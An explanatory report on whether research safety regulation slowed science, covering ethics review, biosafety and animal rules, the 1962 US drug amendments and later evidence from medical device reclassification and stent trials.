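# Did safety regulation slow science? Evidence from drug approval, human and animal research, and laboratory biosafety

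## What rules are at issue, and how would a slowdown show?

Safety regulation of research is the set of binding rules meant to protect people, animals or the public from harm caused by research or its products. Some of these rules are laws, while others are conditions that funding agencies attach to grants or policies that universities impose on their staff. Much of the American system took shape between the 1960s and the 1980s. Congress began to require proof that new drugs work in 1962, passed the first federal law on laboratory animals in 1966, and laid the groundwork for ethics review of studies on people in 1974. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, issued its first rules on recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources.

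Researchers have long complained that such rules slow them down, usually by taking up their time. *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, includes an estimate that the typical academic researcher spends more than 40 percent of research time on administrative and regulatory matters. That estimate covers all administration, not only safety rules. The report's opening chapter gives dollar figures for two compliance costs, research security disclosures and data management and sharing, and neither comes from a safety rule. Regulation has grown, and 62 percent of the federal research regulations and policies adopted or substantially changed since 1991 date from 2014 to 2024. But these figures do not measure how much of the lost time is due to safety rules, or how much science researchers would have produced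 in that time.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) uses a small economic model in which scientists divide their effort between research and safety. Training and paperwork leave less time for experiments, so each result takes more effort to produce. But a safer lab may have fewer interruptions and find it easier to recruit, which would reduce that effort. The net effect could go either way, so it has to be measured.

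### Four kinds of rule

An ethics review board must approve a study on people before it starts. In the United States this is the institutional review board (IRB), whose duties come mainly from the Common Rule, a federal policy that 20 agencies have signed, according to the National Academies. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the US health department's version of the rule, applies to research that a participating agency conducts, funds or regulates. The research must be a systematic investigation that aims at general knowledge, and it must either obtain information or samples from living people or use private records that identify them. Some low-risk work is exempt, such as anonymous surveys, taste tests and harmless experiments in which adults play an online game. The board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and somebody with no tie to the institution.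 It can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and it reviews riskier studies again at least once a year.

Biosafety levels grade laboratories by how well they contain microbes. *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a digest by ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, describes Level 1 as suitable for well-understood microbes that do not usually make healthy adults ill. It calls for little beyond gloves, hand-washing and tidy practice. Level 2 is for agents of moderate risk. Level 3 is for microbes that can kill people who inhale them. Staff enter through two consecutive self-closing doors, air flows inward, and live material is opened only inside a ventilated cabinet. Level 4, for infections that are often fatal and have no vaccine or treatment, adds airlocks, full-body suits with their own air supply and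 a shower on the way out.

The manual behind these levels, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, published by the US public health agency CDC, is "not intended to be a regulatory document". Containment requirements become binding largely through funding. Under NIH's grants policy (*Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*), an organisation that takes NIH money for work on recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA must follow the NIH Guidelines in all such work, including projects NIH does not fund. Researchers register each experiment with their institution's biosafety committee, and some categories also need NIH approval before work starts. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) advises researchers who are unsure of their category to register anyway.

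The Guidelines currently apply to work with engineered genetic material, so work on an unmodified pathogen can fall outside them. In August 2026 NIH proposed to change this. The draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would add natural human pathogens, toxins and prions, and would limit each approval to three years. It would also loosen some requirements. According to NIH's comparison of the current and proposed rules (2026), one or a few members could approve certain low-risk experiments on the committee's behalf, which the current Guidelines forbid. A separate federal programme governs select agents, the pathogens and toxins on the US list of possible weapons. Laboratories that hold them must register, put staff through security checks and accept inspections.

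Animal committees do for experiments on animals roughly what ethics boards do for studies on people. In the United States they are called institutional animal care and use committees (IACUCs), and two sets of federal rules can require one. The Animal Welfare Act applies whoever funds the work but excludes rats, mice and birds bred for research, which are the most common laboratory species. The Public Health Service policy covers all vertebrates, but only at institutions with funding from that service. A private company that works only on mice could therefore be exempt from both, as the National Research Council pointed out in *Science, Medicine, and Animals* (2004). The committee typically has at least five members, including a veterinarian and an outsider who represents the community. Before starting, the researcher must submit a protocol that justifies the species and number of animals,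 explains how the team will limit pain, and documents a search for less painful alternatives and for earlier work that the experiment might needlessly repeat. In Britain the state makes the decision. The 1986 act requires one licence for the project and another for each person who carries out procedures, and government inspectors assess the applications.

Premarket approval is permission from a government agency, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to sell a drug or device. The requirement applies when a maker intends to sell the product. The maker must supply evidence that the product is safe and usually that it works. For a new drug, this means laboratory and animal tests followed by trials on people. The FDA also regulates those trials, under rules that the National Academies call similar but not identical to the Common Rule. A federally funded drug trial can be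 subject to both sets of rules.

### Rules on research and rules on sales

Ethics review, biosafety rules and animal committees govern how research is done, while premarket approval governs the sale of the resulting products. People who argue that safety rules slow science cite evidence on both kinds of regulation, but evidence about one does not easily apply to the other.

Ethics review delays a psychologist's study before it can produce any results, whereas a company can study a molecule in its own laboratory for as long as it likes before seeking FDA approval. The approval rule affects the company's research through the cost of trials and the profit it expects. Such a rule could even increase the amount of research while reducing the number of products, because companies must run trials they would otherwise have skipped. The long argument over the 1962 drug law is therefore mostly about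 medicines reaching patients, and it bears only indirectly on discovery in universities.

### What a cost to science would look like

The most obvious sign of a slowdown is fewer papers or fewer new products. But a laboratory can keep its count steady by spending more, for instance on a technician to keep the safety records, so that each paper costs more. The same study may also come out a year late, which matters to a patient waiting for the result but would hardly change a count over two decades.

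Research can also change direction, with scientists choosing other questions, materials or methods while producing as much as before. Galasso and colleagues note that economists have studied the direction of research much less than its rate. Direction is also harder to measure. For chemists, Galasso and colleagues looked at which compounds a laboratory used and how closely the abstracts of its papers resembled its earlier ones. Work may also move to a country with lighter rules, which would appear as a loss in national figures but might not reduce the world total. People may also leave a field, or students may decide against entering it, and that could take ten years to show in publications.

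If papers on a pathogen fall by a third in the five years after a new rule, the rule may be the cause. But the outbreak that drew researchers to the pathogen may have ended and the grants moved elsewhere, or the tractable questions may have been answered. Galasso and colleagues list other influences on output that economists have measured, including funding incentives, access to research tools, the death of a prominent collaborator and the loss of equipment. Timing also makes a rule's effect hard to isolate, because governments often act when a field is booming and has begun to alarm people, and booms tend to fade with or without a rule.

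A rising number of papers doesn't rule out a slowdown either. If a government tightens the rules on a pathogen and doubles the funding in the same year, the number of papers may rise while the number per dollar falls. The rule's effect depends on how many papers there would have been without it, which can't be found by counting actual papers.

### Comparing with a control group

Researchers usually estimate a rule's effect by finding a control group of laboratories, pathogens, products or countries that resemble the regulated ones but were not subject to the rule. They then compare how much each group changed over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. If the average regulated laboratory went from 10 papers a year to 9 while the average unregulated one went from 10 to 11, the estimated effect would be a loss of two papers a year per regulated laboratory.

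| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated laboratories | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Unregulated laboratories | 10 | 11 | +1 |

The estimated effect is the first change minus the second: −1 − (+1) = −2. A before-and-after comparison would have put the loss at one paper, but the control group suggests that the regulated laboratories would have reached 11 without the regulation, so the estimated loss is two. If their output had instead grown to 10.5, the estimate would still be negative, at −0.5.

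The method assumes that, without the rule, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can check whether the groups were already diverging before the rule, which would make the assumption doubtful. Galasso and colleagues compared "wet" chemistry laboratories at the University of California, which handle hazardous substances and came under stricter rules after a fatal fire, with "dry" ones that do theory and computation. They found no difference in trend before the rules changed, which supports the assumption but can't rule out a later divergence for other reasons. If computers had become much cheaper just after the change, for example, dry laboratories would have published more, and the rules would have seemed to slow the wet ones.

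The method also assumes that the rule does not affect the control group. In the example, both groups might have stayed at 10 without the rule. If one project per laboratory then moved to the unregulated side to avoid the paperwork, the figures would again be 9 and 11 and the estimate −2, even though science as a whole had lost nothing. The method can also underestimate a slowdown. The National Academies observe that universities often interpret policies in the strictest manner out of caution. If they extend a rule to laboratories that it does not strictly cover, the control group slows down as well and the estimated slowdown shrinks. The NIH Guidelines do something similar by design, since they cover unfunded projects at funded institutions. For rules that cover nearly everybody, the only control group left may be another country, which differs in many other ways.

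A rule's effect is also hard to separate from other changes that happened at the same time. The California fire led to stricter rules, but it also made professors more afraid of accidents and liability. Galasso and colleagues point out that fear alone would make scientists put more effort into safety. Their comparison measures the combined effect of the rules and the fear, and the same will be true of studies of most rules that follow a disaster.

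The sign of a regulation's estimated effect can depend on whether the analyst compares numbers of papers or growth rates. If a large regulated field grows from 100 papers to 105 while a small control field grows from 10 to 11, the regulated field has gained four more papers than the control but has grown five percentage points more slowly. The size of the study also matters. A study of a few laboratories will have a wide margin of error, so a finding of no significant effect rules out only effects larger than that margin. There may still be a slowdown that a working scientist would notice.

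### What papers, patents and approvals leave out

Even a perfect control group can't fix a poor measure of scientific output. Papers vary enormously in value, and scientists can split one study into three. Citations help to weigh papers but take years to accumulate. Papers also lag behind the work, so a rule that stops experiments this year may not reduce the count until projects already finished have been published. Patents cover only what someone thought worth protecting, which leaves out most basic science and whatever companies keep secret.

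Counts of new drug approvals are a flawed measure of a slowdown. They usually cover new chemical entities, drugs whose active molecule has not been sold before, and give a breakthrough the same weight as the fifth similar pill. A law that requires proof of effectiveness is also supposed to keep useless drugs off the market, so some fall in the count would mean the law was working. None of these measures includes the benefits of regulation, such as preventing harm to patients and burns to laboratory workers. They also miss much of the burden on scientists, such as working weekends to keep publishing at the same rate.

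Studies that nobody proposed are the hardest to count. An ethics board's refusal leaves a record, but there is none when a doctoral student picks a safer topic to avoid a long fight with the board, and if that topic yields a paper, the number of publications stays the same. Some institutions also avoid risky work. The National Academies report that certain small and medium-sized ones respond to compliance rules by declining research with even a slight risk. A comparison with a control group may detect the loss if enough studies disappear from one field, but it cannot show which questions went unasked or whether the answers would have been valuable.

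## Did the 1962 US drug law reduce the number of new medicines?

Drug companies launched about 42 new chemical entities a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, and about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. In October 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which made premarket approval much more demanding. Economists have argued for fifty years about how much of the decline the law caused and whether the drugs that were never launched would have been worth having.

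### What the amendments changed

Under a 1938 law, a company already had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not reject the application within sixty days, the drug could go on sale. The FDA could not demand evidence that the drug worked, and hardly anybody supervised the human tests done before the application.

The sedative thalidomide exposed the lack of supervision. It caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market because she considered the testing inadequate. But American doctors had received more than 2.5 million tablets for experimental use, as Seidman (1977) recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. The doctors gave the tablets to about 20,000 patients and had no legal duty to tell them that the drug was experimental. Ten of the women who took it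 had deformed babies.

After 1962 a company had to file a plan with the FDA before it gave a new drug to anyone. The plan had to include the results of animal tests and the design of the human tests, and the people tested had to consent. To win approval, the company then had to supply "substantial evidence" that the drug worked, which the law defined as adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The FDA long expected two such trials by default, but changed the default to one in February 2026, according to Filter's *FDA Drops Drug-Approval Standard From Two Controlled Trials to One*. The law also ended automatic approval after sixty days and gave the agency control over advertising claims.

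Paperwork and approval times both grew. According to Seidman, one company, Parke-Davis, submitted 430 pages for a drug in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. The FDA's average approval time for a new chemical entity rose from 7 months before 1962 to 27 months from 1967, according to rough data in Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*.

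Thalidomide's problem was safety, which the 1938 law already covered. The proof-of-efficacy rule addressed a different worry, that doctors were relying on manufacturers' claims and prescribing useless drugs. Its benefit therefore depends on how many useless drugs companies would otherwise have sold.

### Peltzman's estimate

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many drugs companies would have launched without the amendments. He assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect a bigger market, so he related the number of new chemical entities in each year from 1948 to 1962 to earlier changes in demand, such as the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors. When he put the demand figures for the years after 1962 into the same equation, it predicted about 41 new chemical entities a year. Companies actually launched 16 a year, and Peltzman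 attributed the whole gap of 25 to the amendments.

| Period | New chemical entities per year | Other new drugs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

These are Peltzman's counts. The last column covers new combinations of existing drugs and copies under new brand names.

Peltzman's second step was to estimate how much the law saved consumers by keeping out ineffective drugs. If manufacturers had been fooling doctors, demand for a typical new drug should have started too high and dropped as doctors learned how well it worked. Peltzman estimated demand for pre-1962 drugs shortly after launch and again four years later, and found little difference. He concluded that consumers had wasted little money on ineffective drugs, and that the law saved them roughly $100 million a year by reducing that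 waste.

A patient who would have paid $10 for a drug that costs $6 gains $4, which economists call consumer surplus. Peltzman estimated that consumers lost $300 million to $400 million of this surplus a year because companies launched fewer drugs and sold less of others when they could tell doctors less. Older drugs also faced less competition and so cost more, which added about $50 million to the loss. He put the net loss at about $250 million to $350 million a year and compared it to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

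His figures on safety were more speculative. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) reports them as a loss of about $200 million a year from delays to especially effective drugs and a gain of less than $50 million from fewer drug disasters.

Nearly all of the loss comes from drugs that were never launched, so the result depends heavily on the prediction of 41 a year. If companies would have launched 30, the law prevented 14 drugs a year instead of 25. Peltzman's equation contains only demand, so his estimate of the law's effect includes anything else that made drugs harder to develop after 1962.

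### Had the fall already begun?

Gieringer notes that the slowdown started some months before the amendments took effect, and the FDA made the same point in 1973 during Senate subcommittee hearings on Peltzman's work. Peltzman replied that he had allowed for this, since his model showed that the relation between demand and new drugs changed after 1962. His table partly supports both sides. New chemical entities peaked in 1959–62, but the number of other new drugs had already fallen by about a third from the previous four years.

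The thalidomide disaster may also have changed behaviour independently of the 1962 law. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued at the hearings that doctors would hesitate to prescribe new drugs and that companies would hesitate to risk their reputations on them. Lebergott said launches would have fallen "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Peltzman had attributed the lower demand for new drugs after 1962 to the limits on advertising, but more cautious doctors would produce the same pattern. The California laboratory fire may likewise have changed behaviour independently of regulation.

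### Were the missing drugs worthless?

Grabowski (1976) reports in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* that Peltzman found at most about 10 percent of new drugs before 1962 were ineffective, based on ratings by hospitals, panels advising state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association. That would be around four drugs a year, far below the annual shortfall of 25. The share of ineffective drugs was roughly the same after the law.

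The FDA replied that the losses were mostly drugs of little importance, and that companies had kept producing truly important ones at a steady rate. This is hard to judge because the agency kept changing its list of important drugs. Grabowski prints four versions, drawn up between 1971 and 1974. On the 1971 list, the number of important drugs fell 37 percent, from 116 in the eight years ending in 1962 to 73 in the next eight. The drop was 20 percent on the 1972 list and 11 percent on the 1973 list. On the 1974 list, which the FDA used to defend its position in Congress, the number barely changed, from 35 to 34.

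Even the least favourable of these lists shows a smaller fall than the roughly 60 percent drop in all new chemical entities, which gives the FDA's argument some support. But sales data are evidence against it. If the law had mainly removed trivial products, the average new drug's share of all prescriptions should have risen after 1962, but it stayed at about a tenth of one percent.

Sales are a questionable measure of medical value, though, and this was the main complaint at the Senate hearings. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired them, cited a drug that doctors prescribed frequently even though experts thought they should hardly ever use it. Gieringer adds that worthless patent medicines had often made a lot of money. Peltzman's four-year test would therefore miss a useless drug that doctors still liked.

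Nelson also pressed Peltzman to name one significant drug that was available in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, declined to rest his case on examples but mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. They suited some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not tolerate the American alternative. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s.

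### Had companies run out of ideas?

Alexander Schmidt, who headed the FDA in the mid-1970s, offered another explanation. He argued that the 1950s had produced antibiotics, tranquillisers and drugs for high blood pressure, and that the easy discoveries were now used up. He pointed out that drug launches had also fallen in Britain, France and West Germany, where the American law did not apply.

In 1972, the economist Martin Baily had already tried to separate the effect of regulation from the depletion of research opportunities. He modelled the number of new drugs per dollar of research from 1954 to 1969, with one variable for the 1962 law and another for depletion, measured by how many drugs companies had introduced over an earlier seven-year period. Both had an effect, and with depletion held constant, the law multiplied the cost of a new drug by 3.8. But when Grabowski and colleagues added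 five more years of data, the depletion variable, which was a poor measure of how many ideas were left, no longer had a detectable effect.

They used Britain as a control group instead. A worldwide shortage of new ideas should have hurt British laboratories too. So should fear after thalidomide, which had been sold in Britain, and better but costlier methods of safety testing. But British rules were looser throughout the 1960s. In 1963 Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs before sale, but it did not require proof of efficacy until 1971.

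Grabowski and colleagues counted the new chemical entities that each country's laboratories had discovered and launched at home, then divided that count by research spending about five years earlier.

| Period | US: new drugs per $1 million of research | UK: new drugs per $1 million of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

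Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of drugs per million dollars fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. This difference-in-differences comparison suggests that the American law did harm only if the declines are measured as proportions. In absolute terms Britain lost more, 0.264 drugs per million dollars against 0.193, which taken literally would mean that the law had helped. Proportions make more sense here because the two countries started at such different levels and the British figures depend on an exchange rate.

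The timing also fits a sudden shock in the United States. American productivity fell by more than three-quarters between the first two periods and then declined more slowly. British productivity fell more steadily until the early 1970s, when Britain tightened its own rules.

Grabowski and colleagues estimated the law's effect by assuming that without it American productivity would have declined at the British rate of 15 percent a year. After accounting for that decline, they found that the amendments had multiplied the cost of a new drug by 2.3. Their lowest estimate was 1.8, which came from measuring regulation by the FDA's approval time and allowing for longer development times. They considered these figures conservative because British rules had also tightened somewhat in 1963 and British companies developed many drugs with American buyers in mind. Both would have lowered British productivity,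 but the method attributes the whole British decline to causes other than the amendments.

If each new drug costs 1.8 to 2.3 times as much, the same research budget produces 44 to 57 percent fewer drugs. Other estimates are near this range. Peltzman found that American launches had fallen 54 percent relative to British ones, and Gieringer cites work by Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, that attributed a 60 percent reduction to regulation.

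So the law probably had a large effect, but its share of the decline is hard to determine. The British series has only two years before 1962, too few to show whether the countries were already diverging, and the comparison attributes the effects of anything else peculiar to America to regulation. Some of the effect of regulation also came from the way officials applied the law. FDA staff told Seidman about one official who could block heart drugs and distrusted whatever companies said. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drug between 1968 and 1972. Its managers then began to remove the bottlenecks, and by 1974 William Wardell, a pharmacologist who had been one of the agency's main critics, told Congress that it had improved markedly.

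Wardell compared the medicines available in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. Britain was well ahead, and Wardell judged that it had gained useful drugs with little harm from side effects. Part of the American loss was delay, and counting launches in one country does not distinguish delayed drugs from drugs that nobody ever developed.

### Earlier in the pipeline, and abroad

The number of new compounds that companies took into human tests also seems to have dropped sharply in the mid-1960s. Companies had no duty to report such tests before the amendments, so any comparison with the 1950s relies on their own records. The FDA's rejection of useless drugs at the end of the process can't explain a drop at this earlier stage. Companies were giving up on compounds earlier or had fewer to try. The cost of the new testing rules could explain why they gave up earlier, but it doesn't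 easily explain a shortage of compounds.

After the law passed, a larger share of the drugs that companies tested in humans failed. In the 1950s, about one in three drugs that entered human testing reached the market. Of the drugs that 15 large companies began testing in humans between 1963 and 1967, only 7.1 percent had won approval by April 1974. Either the efficacy rule or a shortage of good ideas for new drugs would be expected to raise the failure rate.

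Some drug testing and first launches moved overseas. Large American companies did virtually all their first human tests at home before 1966 but about half of them abroad by 1974, according to research cited in Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977). Of 57 American-discovered drugs that went on sale in Britain in 1960–62, 38 had been available in the United States first. Of 28 that went on sale in Britain in 1972–74, only 8 had been available in the United States first, and 12 had still not reached American patients when Grabowski and Vernon compiled the figures.

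The number of companies launching at least one new chemical entity in the United States fell from 51 in 1957–61 to 23 in 1967–71, as smaller companies dropped out. Grabowski and Vernon think the higher costs favoured large multinationals, which could test and sell abroad while they waited for the FDA.

### Generic drugs and the 2020 vaccines

Peltzman had to guess at the value of drugs that did not exist. Mulligan (*Peltzman Revisited*, 2021) looked for cases where the value of faster approval is easier to see.

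One case is generic drugs, which are copies of medicines whose patents have expired. Doctors have already used the original for years, so restricting copies does little to protect patients from ineffective drugs. After a change of law and leadership in 2017, the FDA approved 1,754 generics in two years, up from 1,286 in the previous two. Prescription prices fell 1.5 percent relative to other prices, having risen 3.7 percent before. Using a model of competition between manufacturers, Mulligan estimated society's gain from easier entry between 2012 and 2020 at about one percent of what a drug earns under patent. Peltzman estimated the loss from the 1962 law at about eight percent of industry revenue. Easier approval of generics mostly affects prices, but cheaper copies also reduce the reward for inventing the original.

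The other case is the Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna settled on the genetic sequence for its vaccine on 13 January 2020 and had made a first batch for trials by 7 February. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, much sooner than most experts had predicted. Mulligan calculated that a further six-month delay would have cost the United States about $470 billion, assuming 250,000 deaths in that time, a vaccine that prevents 90 percent of them, and a value of $2.1 million per death averted, adjusted for the age and health of the people who were dying. A second method adds the work, schooling and other activity that people would have given up while they waited. It gives a cost of $0.7 trillion to $2 trillion, depending on how much the vaccine would have revived the economy.

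Mulligan also argues, as Peltzman did not, that people waiting for an approved product turn to substitutes that nobody has to prove safe or effective. In the pandemic these included closing schools and skipping medical appointments. By this argument, an estimate of the harm the FDA prevents should subtract the harm these substitutes cause.

The vaccine figures show how much harm delay can do when millions of people need the same product at once, which is true of few drugs. They are also weak evidence against the efficacy rule itself, because both vaccines went through large controlled trials before the FDA authorised them. Quicker review helped speed them up, but so did a government programme of about $20 billion that paid for research, ordered doses in advance and had companies manufacture while the trials were still running.

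### The long fall in drugs per research dollar

The 1962 law also came during a much longer decline. Jack Scannell and three co-authors calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Grabowski and colleagues had earlier estimated that American drug research productivity was already falling by about 10 percent a year between 1954 and 1960.

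A single law should cause a single drop, perhaps spread over a few years while companies adjust, so the 1962 law can't easily explain a decline that started a decade earlier and lasted half a century. Regulation as a whole might explain it if each drug scandal leads to stricter demands that nobody later relaxes, and Scannell's group included a cautious regulator among their suggested causes. They also pointed out that a new drug has to be better than the old ones, which are often good and, once their patents expire, cheap, so each success makes the next one harder. Their other suggestions were that companies had spent too freely and had relied too much on screening huge numbers of molecules against single biological targets.

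The number of new drugs recovered while the efficacy rule stayed in force. The FDA approved 1,355 new products between 1980 and 2022, about 32 a year, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. That total includes biological products that the early counts mostly left out. Research spending grew much faster than the number of new drugs.

Part of the trend may come from how the ratio is calculated. It divides new drugs by all research spending, but companies also spend research money on new doses and combinations of drugs they already sell. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only about half of American drug research spending between 1961 and 1967 went towards new chemical entities. If that share changes over the decades, the ratio changes even if new drugs are no harder to find.

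## How have approval rules since then changed what gets developed?

The 1962 law covered every new drug at once, so the best control group economists could find was another country. Later researchers have had better comparisons. The FDA has moved some medical devices to lighter rules but not similar ones, Europe and the United States have tested the same devices differently, and some cancer drugs need much longer trials than others.

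### The three device classes

In 1976 Congress extended the FDA's authority to medical devices, which range from tongue depressors to pacemakers. The agency sorts them into more than 5,000 types and puts each type in one of three risk classes.

Class I covers low-risk products, about 41 percent of device types, and usually the maker only has to register its factory. Class II covers moderate-risk products, about 56 percent of types. The maker normally files a "510(k)" application arguing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and seldom includes clinical data. Class III covers products with high or poorly understood risks, about 2 percent of types, and generally requires full premarket approval, with evidence from trials on patients. In a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies, the average self-reported cost of dealing with the FDA was $24 million for a 510(k)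 device and $75 million for one that needed premarket approval.

A markedly new kind of device starts in class III by default, because nobody yet knows how it fails. The FDA can move the whole type to a lower class later, when it has more evidence.

### What happened when devices moved down a class

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, used these moves to estimate how much the stricter classes had held back development. He studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from class III to class II on its own initiative, in changes announced between 1988 and 2015. They include daily-wear soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines, shock-wave machines for kidney stones and implants that fuse vertebrae. He also studied about 120 types, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing, that moved from class II to class I in 1996 and 1998.

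Rogers left out moves to class II that a manufacturer had petitioned for. A company is likely to petition when it already has something to sell, and in those cases patents jumped in the year of the announcement. When the FDA acted without a petition, its timing seems to have had little to do with new inventions. The agency took about ten years to move the contact lenses, largely because the evidence it needed was in companies' confidential applications.

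He used three control groups. His preferred one was device types that never moved but had similar numbers of patents and submissions over the previous five years. The second was devices for similar conditions. For example, extended-wear contact lenses, which stayed in class III, were a control for daily-wear ones. The third was types that the FDA moved only after the study period. The moved devices were not diverging from the controls before the change.

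| Per device type per year | Before the move | Estimated change against matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Class III to II** | | |
| Patents | 8.25 | +11.62 |
| New devices submitted | 0.95 | +3.00 |
| New firms submitting | 0.07 | +0.42 |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 (borderline) |
| **Class II to I** | | |
| Patents | 16.46 | +10.35 (not significant) |
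| Reported hospitalisations | 0.14 | −1.77 |
| Reported deaths | 0.21 | −0.43 (borderline) |

After the FDA moved a type of medical device from class III to class II, patents rose by about 140 percent and submissions by about 315 percent. The estimated rise in patents was closer to 300 percent with the other two control groups. Submissions rose immediately and patents rose over several years, probably because companies first launched products they had shelved or already sold in Europe, and then invested in new ones. Firms with the least experience of FDA delays gained most, submitting about 850 percent more devices, compared with 50 percent for the most experienced.

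These percentages are so large partly because the starting counts were low. The average device type went from one new device a year to about four. Rogers reports a 600 percent rise in new firms, which amounts to one extra new firm every two or three years.

The patent figure also depends on the method. Rogers linked patents to device types by searching for words from the FDA's descriptions, which also picks up drugs and other products used alongside a device. When he kept only the patents that a language model had classed as devices, the gain shrank from about 12 a year to 8. When he used a statistical model that estimates proportional changes directly, the rise was roughly 80 percent instead of 140. Some of the increase may also have come from inventors switching from related devices. Rogers found no significant drop in patents on those devices, but his estimate is too imprecise to rule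 one out. The increase is large in all of these estimates, but they rest on only 12 device types.

Moving devices from class II to class I had a much smaller effect on invention. Patents rose by 62 percent relative to the matched controls, but the margin of error includes no change. When Rogers counted only health patents other than drugs, the increase nearly disappeared. The effect on prices was clearer. Outpatient procedures that use these devices became about 32 percent cheaper by his main estimate, and about 14 percent cheaper when human coders instead of a language model matched devices to procedures.

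### Did the devices become less safe?

Rogers concludes that serious adverse events (deaths, hospitalisations, disabilities and life-threatening incidents) did not rise significantly after device types moved from class III to class II. This holds for the combined count, but reported hospitalisations rose significantly against the matched controls, by about three a year per device type. Comparisons with the other two control groups show increases of similar size, with wider margins of error. In slides on an earlier version of the study, Rogers wrote that these moves "may decrease product safety". It isn't clear whether each device became riskier, because more devices in use would also produce more reports, and Rogers could link only three of the 12 types to records of how often doctors used them.

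After device types moved from class II to class I, serious events fell relative to the controls. Reports rose in both groups, but less for the devices that had moved. This is why reported hospitalisations could fall by 1.77 a year relative to the controls, even though a device type had only 0.14 a year.

Matthew Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, explained why reports went up in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, his slides on the earlier version of the study. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, about when many of the class II devices moved. Fiedler argued that the earlier counts were so low that similar trends before the move are weak evidence that the groups' trends would have stayed similar without it. He suggested using only the kinds of report that the database had captured throughout. The December 2025 version of the study includes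 a similar check, in which serious reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell. Recalls of the moved devices also fell by about half, starting some seven years after the change.

Rogers attributes the improvement mainly to lawsuits. In the early 1990s, courts generally held that FDA clearance protected a device's maker from many injury claims. Class I devices have no clearance, so makers whose devices moved to class I lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. Large companies improved more than small ones, which fits this explanation because a small company can escape a ruinous judgment through bankruptcy. In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 other device types to class I. Most of their makers already lacked this protection, and the devices' safety did not change.

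The timing complicates this explanation, though. In 1996, the Supreme Court's decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* removed much of Class II devices' protection from lawsuits, whether or not the FDA moved them, so the types that moved in 1998 had already lost it. Lawsuits may well have made the devices safer, but some of the improvement would then be due to the court's decision rather than the change of class.

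His other explanation is that the technology was mature. Once a device has been in use for decades, engineers know how it fails and can write that knowledge into standards. Rogers estimated the effect of a move separately for each device type and compared it with the type's age. After a move from class III to class II, the share of reports that were serious tended to rise for types less than about 30 years old and fall for older ones. For moves from class II to class I, the dividing line was about 63 years, but the evidence was weaker. Patents also rose most for the younger class III types, so the moves that would encourage the most invention are also the most likely to cause harm.

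All of this evidence concerns improvements to established devices, and none of the devices Rogers studied was life-sustaining. The FDA had also chosen the class III types to move because it judged that lighter rules would be enough for them. Fiedler considers the results for these moves "likely not readily generalizable" even to other class III devices.

### What doctors learned from stent trials

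Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, examined coronary stents, small tubes that hold a narrowed heart artery open. Stents are a class III product, and companies were still changing them quickly. Between 2004 and 2013, makers in the United States had to show that a new stent was safe and effective, which often took a large randomised trial. In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies certified only safety.

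European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But the 81 percent of European stents that never reached America made up only 23 percent of the stents European doctors used.

The stricter rule also produced more information. Researchers had published a trial for 85 percent of FDA-approved stents, compared with 20 percent of those sold only in Europe. Trials of the FDA-approved stents averaged 1,313 patients, compared with 280 for the European-only stents, and the extra patients added about nine months.

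To find out whether the information from trials was worth the wait, Grennan and Town looked at stents that European hospitals were already using while American trials were under way. Use of these stents grew and became steadier over time, unlike use of stents that were not in American trials. The stents in trials were better on average to begin with, which could have explained their growth. But the spread in results and in use was similar for both groups at launch, so doctors seem to have been equally unsure about them. Grennan and Town concluded that European doctors were learning from the American trials and almost nothing from ordinary use, since nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and how the patient fared.

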